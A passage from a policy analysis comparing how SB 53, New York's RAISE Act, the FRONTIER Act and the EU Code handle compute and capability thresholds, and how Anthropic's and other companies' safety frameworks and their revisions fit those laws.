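| SB 1047, final text | State agency, for compute only | Up or down | Yearly from 2027 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Periodic review |
| SB 53 | Legislature, on an agency's advice | Up or down | Advice yearly from 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce | Up only | Review at least every two years |
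| Anthropic, 2026 | An agency reviews; who decides is unclear | Not limited | Yearly review |
| EU AI Act | EU AI Office | Up or down | No automatic formula |

Sacks's objection is a reason to raise the compute threshold over time, and the objection about cheap models is a reason to lower it. The FRONTIER Act allows officials only to raise it. SB 1047 had the most useful design of the group, because its agency could raise or lower the compute figures while the dollar amounts protected small developers.

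California's current rule can be adjusted in either direction, but only slowly. If the legislature took a year to act on the Department of Technology's advice, the largest training runs could grow fivefold in that time.

Anthropic's 2026 framework adjusts its $500 million threshold for inflation. This is sensible but makes almost no difference, because at 3 percent inflation the threshold would be about $580 million after five years, a tiny change compared with the growth in compute.

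Kumar and Manning examine a threshold that would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They expect it to cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, whereas a fixed threshold would cover more each year. The largest known run is 5 × 10^26, so the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25, and it would cover the invented laboratory but not the software company.

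After a year of fivefold growth, the threshold would be 2.5 × 10^26, and the laboratory's model would no longer be covered, even though it was as dangerous as before. Developers would also struggle to plan, because whether the law covered them would depend on how large a model a rival had trained, possibly in secret. A moving threshold would keep a regulator's workload steady, but legislators would need to pair it with a capability threshold to keep known dangers covered.

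## How the laws treat companies' own safety levels

No American frontier AI law uses a capability threshold to decide which developers it covers. SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act do require large developers to write down their own capability thresholds, stating which abilities they treat as dangerous. None of the three defines those abilities or specifies the safeguards each ability requires.

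### The clauses compared

California's SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects. One is defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law expressly allows several tiers of thresholds, such as OpenAI's High and Critical, but a company with only one threshold also complies. Another subject is applying safeguards in response to those assessments. These two items contain the basic idea of a safety level, which is that a particular ability triggers particular precautions, but the company chooses both.

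SB 53's harm threshold puts one limit on companies' freedom to define their own safety levels. A company's thresholds must identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as starting at 51 deaths or serious injuries. If a company's only biological threshold were a model that could help start a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, the attorney general could argue that the framework ignored attacks that would kill a few hundred people. The state has no comparable argument about how skilled the attacker must be, how reliable the model's help must be, or which tests the company should run.

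New York made a similar change when it amended the RAISE Act. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original text required a protocol that specified protections against critical harm, described cybersecurity and testing, and named senior staff responsible for compliance. The amended law requires a framework describing how the developer handles thresholds for catastrophic risk. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the law also lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules. New York may therefore be able to add detail that California could add only by passing another bill.

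The clause in the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act is less carefully drafted. A large developer must identify the "risk thresholds" it uses and assess each frontier model against them. The term is confusing because Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung reserve it for limits on the likelihood and severity of harm, while the bill uses it for capabilities. The bill neither mentions nor rules out multiple tiers. It also has no counterpart to California's item on applying safeguards. A company must review its "mitigation" before releasing a model, but it need not explain which safeguards follow from which threshold. That link is the essential part of a safety level, and a committee should restore it.

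| Subject | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Developer defines its own; several tiers expressly allowed | Developer defines its own | Developer identifies its own |
| Safeguards at each threshold | Developer describes how it applies them | None prescribed | Developer reviews them before release |
| Material change to the framework | New text and justification within 30 days | New text and justification within 30 days | Justification within 30 days |
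| Power to make further rules | None on the content of frameworks | New state office | Under Secretary sets minimum requirements |

None of these texts names Anthropic's ASLs or creates an equivalent scale. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for companies that want to comply with both the Code and SB 53. A company using it defines risk tiers for each danger, including at least one that its models have not yet reached, and describes the safeguards required at each tier. A model reaches METR's sample tier for hacking if it can solve, half the time, security challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company would need security strong enough to stop most attackers from stealing the weights. But METR points out that the Code does not prescribe these tiers or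 safeguards, so a company could propose eighty hours instead of eight.

### How company levels enter a legal document

Anthropic was the first major company to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, on December 19, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for this rather than using its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The framework has a tiered system for evaluating models' abilities in cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage, and loss of control. Anthropic said the framework would serve for SB 53 and other regulations, while the RSP would remain a voluntary policy that might go beyond the law or otherwise differ from it.

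The split determines which promises California can enforce. SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", and Anthropic has designated the compliance document as that framework. If Anthropic broke a promise found only in the RSP, such as its promise to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, it would probably not violate that clause. It could still break the law by making a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

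The two documents also differ in what they count as catastrophic. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says in a footnote that it concerns the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and that the company addresses SB 53's specific definition elsewhere.

There is a reasonable case for keeping a company's voluntary safety policy separate from the framework that SB 53 requires. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. If a company had promised to meet that deadline and use those techniques in its SB 53 framework, the same lapses could lead to a penalty, though a small one, since the amount depends on severity. A company can avoid this risk by promising to run evaluations "regularly" instead of every three months. Punishing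 broken promises therefore gives companies a reason to make vaguer ones. A separate voluntary policy lets a company keep its more ambitious promises, although nobody can enforce them.

OpenAI (2026) made a similar split on May 28 with its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers SB 53 and the EU Code. Its Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how it manages severe risks, including practices that go beyond the law, and the new document applies the relevant parts of it. If OpenAI included its High threshold in that document, releasing a High model without the promised safeguards would violate California law, even though legislators never voted on the definition of High.

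Google's Critical Capability Levels need little change to fit SB 53's clause, since Google already uses them to identify models that could cause severe harm. The clause also allows extra tiers such as Google's lower Tracked Capability Levels. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI among the companies that published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached.

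The website TensorFeed notes that companies can revise their voluntary policies whenever they want but cannot "quietly walk back" their compliance frameworks. SB 53 does let a company weaken its compliance framework, as long as it does so openly.

### When a company changes its levels

SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days to publish and justify a material change to its framework. Suppose a company's framework requires extra safeguards once a model can help someone with an undergraduate biology degree make a dangerous pathogen, and the company changes this to someone with a doctorate. It must publish the new threshold and its reasons, but it doesn't need anyone's permission, and SB 53 sets no standard for how good the reasons must be.

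The attorney general can seek a penalty if the company publishes no justification, doesn't follow its own framework, or makes a false or misleading statement about its compliance. Good-faith statements are exempt if they were reasonable at the time. The attorney general cannot object that the new threshold is too high, except perhaps by showing that the framework no longer addresses catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

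SB 53 does not specify whether the old version of a framework still binds a company during the 30 days it has to publish a change. For example, a company could relax a threshold on March 1, release a model on March 2 that the old threshold would have held back, and publish the change on March 31. The attorney general would have a good argument that the old version still applied, because the law requires companies to comply with the framework they have published. The company would also have to summarise its risk assessments when it released the model, so outsiders might notice the discrepancy before the change was published.

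Companies also have some room to argue about which changes are material. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic changed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision, reasoning that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, not from theft by a few employees. Someone worried about spies among the employees might well call the change material. SB 53 doesn't define "material." The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to write criteria for it within 180 days.

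New York's rule on changes is close to California's, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, differs more on enforcement. Its general ban covers only knowingly false statements in the reports companies publish when they release a model. Separate clauses penalise false registration details and, for very large developers, material misrepresentations or omissions in the reports they send the Under Secretary after a verifier's assessment. The ban in California's SB 53 covers any materially misleading statement about whether a company follows its framework. But the FRONTIER Act would let the attorney general ask a court to order a company to follow its framework, while SB 53 provides only for a penalty.

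### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic issued nine versions of the RSP between September 2023 and July 2026.

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Sorts models into ASLs, each with a list of safeguards |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Makes ASLs sets of safeguards, with separate capability thresholds that trigger them |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programs; drops the promise to define the next level in advance |
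| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 security |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Keeps ASLs only for existing safeguards; adds risk reports and outside review |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Redefines the threshold for automated AI research |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, request outside reviews and approve reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
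| 3.4 | July 2026 | Redefines the threshold for automated AI research again |

Several of these changes undid parts of the original design. In 2023, early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without help were enough to trigger ASL-3. Version 2.0 made these signs a "checkpoint", at which Anthropic would test the model further and prepare stronger safeguards faster. They no longer triggered ASL-3 automatically, because Anthropic had decided that this ability, at the level it first had in mind, did not require ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.0 also stopped specifying fixed tests and instead required Anthropic to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, because its most accurate tests were changing too often for its board to approve them in advance.

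In version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic stopped promising to define each level before reaching the one below it, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Four months later, the EU finalised a code that asks companies to make a similar promise.

Version 3.0 made the largest change by ending the unconditional promise in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) to hold dangerous models back until their safeguards were adequate. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could automate AI research if the company has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors at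 that level have strong safeguards that it has yet to match.

In the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the policy's rewrite argued that some of the old requirements had distorted Anthropic's safety work. The post also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing regardless of what its competitors did. GovAI thinks being honest about constraints is better, on balance, than making commitments a company won't keep, but reserves judgement on whether the new version will do good overall.

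Such lines are hard to draw, and Anthropic admitted that its threshold for automated AI research "has proven difficult to operationalize". A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if capabilities normally improve by an effective factor of 9 a year, they would have to improve by a factor of 81. In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools merely keep progress steady while other sources of progress slow down.

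A regulator would have struggled to contest any of these revisions under SB 53, even if the RSP had been Anthropic's legal framework. Anthropic published its reasons each time, which is all the law requires.

### Whether Anthropic's legislative proposal follows its newer policy

The June 2026 framework for legislation resembles the 2026 policy far more than it resembles the original ASLs.

| Feature | 2023 policy | July 2026 policy | June 2026 proposal |
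|---|---|---|---|
| Levels with lists of safeguards | Yes | Only for existing safeguards | No |
| Report on overall risk | No | Every three to six months | At least every six months |
| Outside review of that report | No such report | Required if it covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks | Required regularly of every covered developer |
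| What reviewers can see | No such review | The report, and some answers to questions | The report, the most capable models, and answers to questions |

The two 2026 documents also share some wording. In both, reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information, how rigorous it is, whether its redactions are appropriate, and whether they disagree with its main claims. They must also keep secret "proprietary details such as model architecture, cost, or size". The policy's changelog lists no rewrite of these terms after February, so they probably date from then, four months before the proposal. Anthropic seems to have drafted this part of its proposal from its own rules.

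Anthropic's proposal asks Congress to require more outside review than the company had promised voluntarily in its own policy. The proposal would require every covered developer to get an outside review, while Anthropic noted in February that its policy did not yet require one for its current models. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that some safeguards are practical only if competitors adopt them too.

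The proposal's list of risks matches the RSP's less well. The RSP has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research, but none for cyberattacks, which both the proposal and Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53 include.

### Company levels or government levels

Anthropic's experience is the best evidence for letting companies set their own safety levels. Its first policy called for a sixfold safety buffer between the models it had tested and the next threshold. A year later it concluded that nobody could yet predict such buffers with confidence. If a regulator had made that number binding, companies would have had to meet a standard they could not measure. By 2026 Anthropic considered any specific list of controls for future models "overly rigid".

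There is also a political argument, though its evidence is about which laws can pass rather than which ones work. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals had made little progress, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53 "very light-touch".

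SB 53's findings support the case for common levels. Legislators found that some developers' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient, and they called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". But the law standardises only the subjects a framework must address, not its thresholds. So a reader who learns that one company rates its model High and another applies ASL-3 safeguards cannot tell which model is more dangerous.

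Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scores the law, also known as SB 53, against ten principles and concludes that it makes companies disclose what they intend to do without ensuring that their compliance is verified. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that transparency is not enough when companies have already found people using their models for cyberattacks. The Future of Life Institute thinks company frameworks have "weak teeth", partly because some lack numerical thresholds and independent audits.

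Competition is a stronger argument for common levels than any of these. Anthropic rewrote its policy because it thought one company could not keep strict levels while its rivals kept loose ones. SB 53 lets the strict company relax its thresholds to match, so it does not solve that problem. Common levels would bind every company. Anthropic accepts much of this argument. In its current policy, it concludes that third parties should probably decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

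Government safety levels could specify outcomes instead of controls. For example, a regulator could require every large developer to show that its models would not significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, and let the company choose its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry take roughly this form. Most of the RSP's revisions would not have required changing such a rule, though a similar rule on automated research would have needed rewriting twice in 2026.

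### What the FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements would change

The FRONTIER Act could produce common levels of this kind. The Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for every subject that a framework must address, including thresholds. These requirements would be due about six months before the first frameworks. A company whose threshold fell short of the minimum would violate the act even if it followed its own framework and published its reasons.

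The bill does not make clear whether the Under Secretary could choose a company's thresholds or only require it to have measurable ones. A company could argue in court for the narrower reading, because the bill refers to thresholds "utilized by such developer". The Under Secretary could answer that "minimum requirements" would mean little if any threshold a company chose would satisfy them. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

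Licensed verifiers, which only very large developers must hire, could also make companies' safety levels more alike. A licence applicant must submit the benchmarks and methods it would use to judge a company's framework, and the Under Secretary must find them adequate. If the Under Secretary approved only verifiers that used the same demanding biological test, that test would become a common standard, even if companies labelled their levels differently. The standard could change without a new law, because the Under Secretary must revoke the licence of a verifier whose methods have become obsolete. If a very large developer loosened a threshold, its verifier would have to judge the result within six months.

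Developers in the middle tier would have only compliance auditors, so the minimum requirements would be the main outside influence on where they set their thresholds. If the Under Secretary wrote lenient requirements, these companies would have almost as much freedom as under SB 53.
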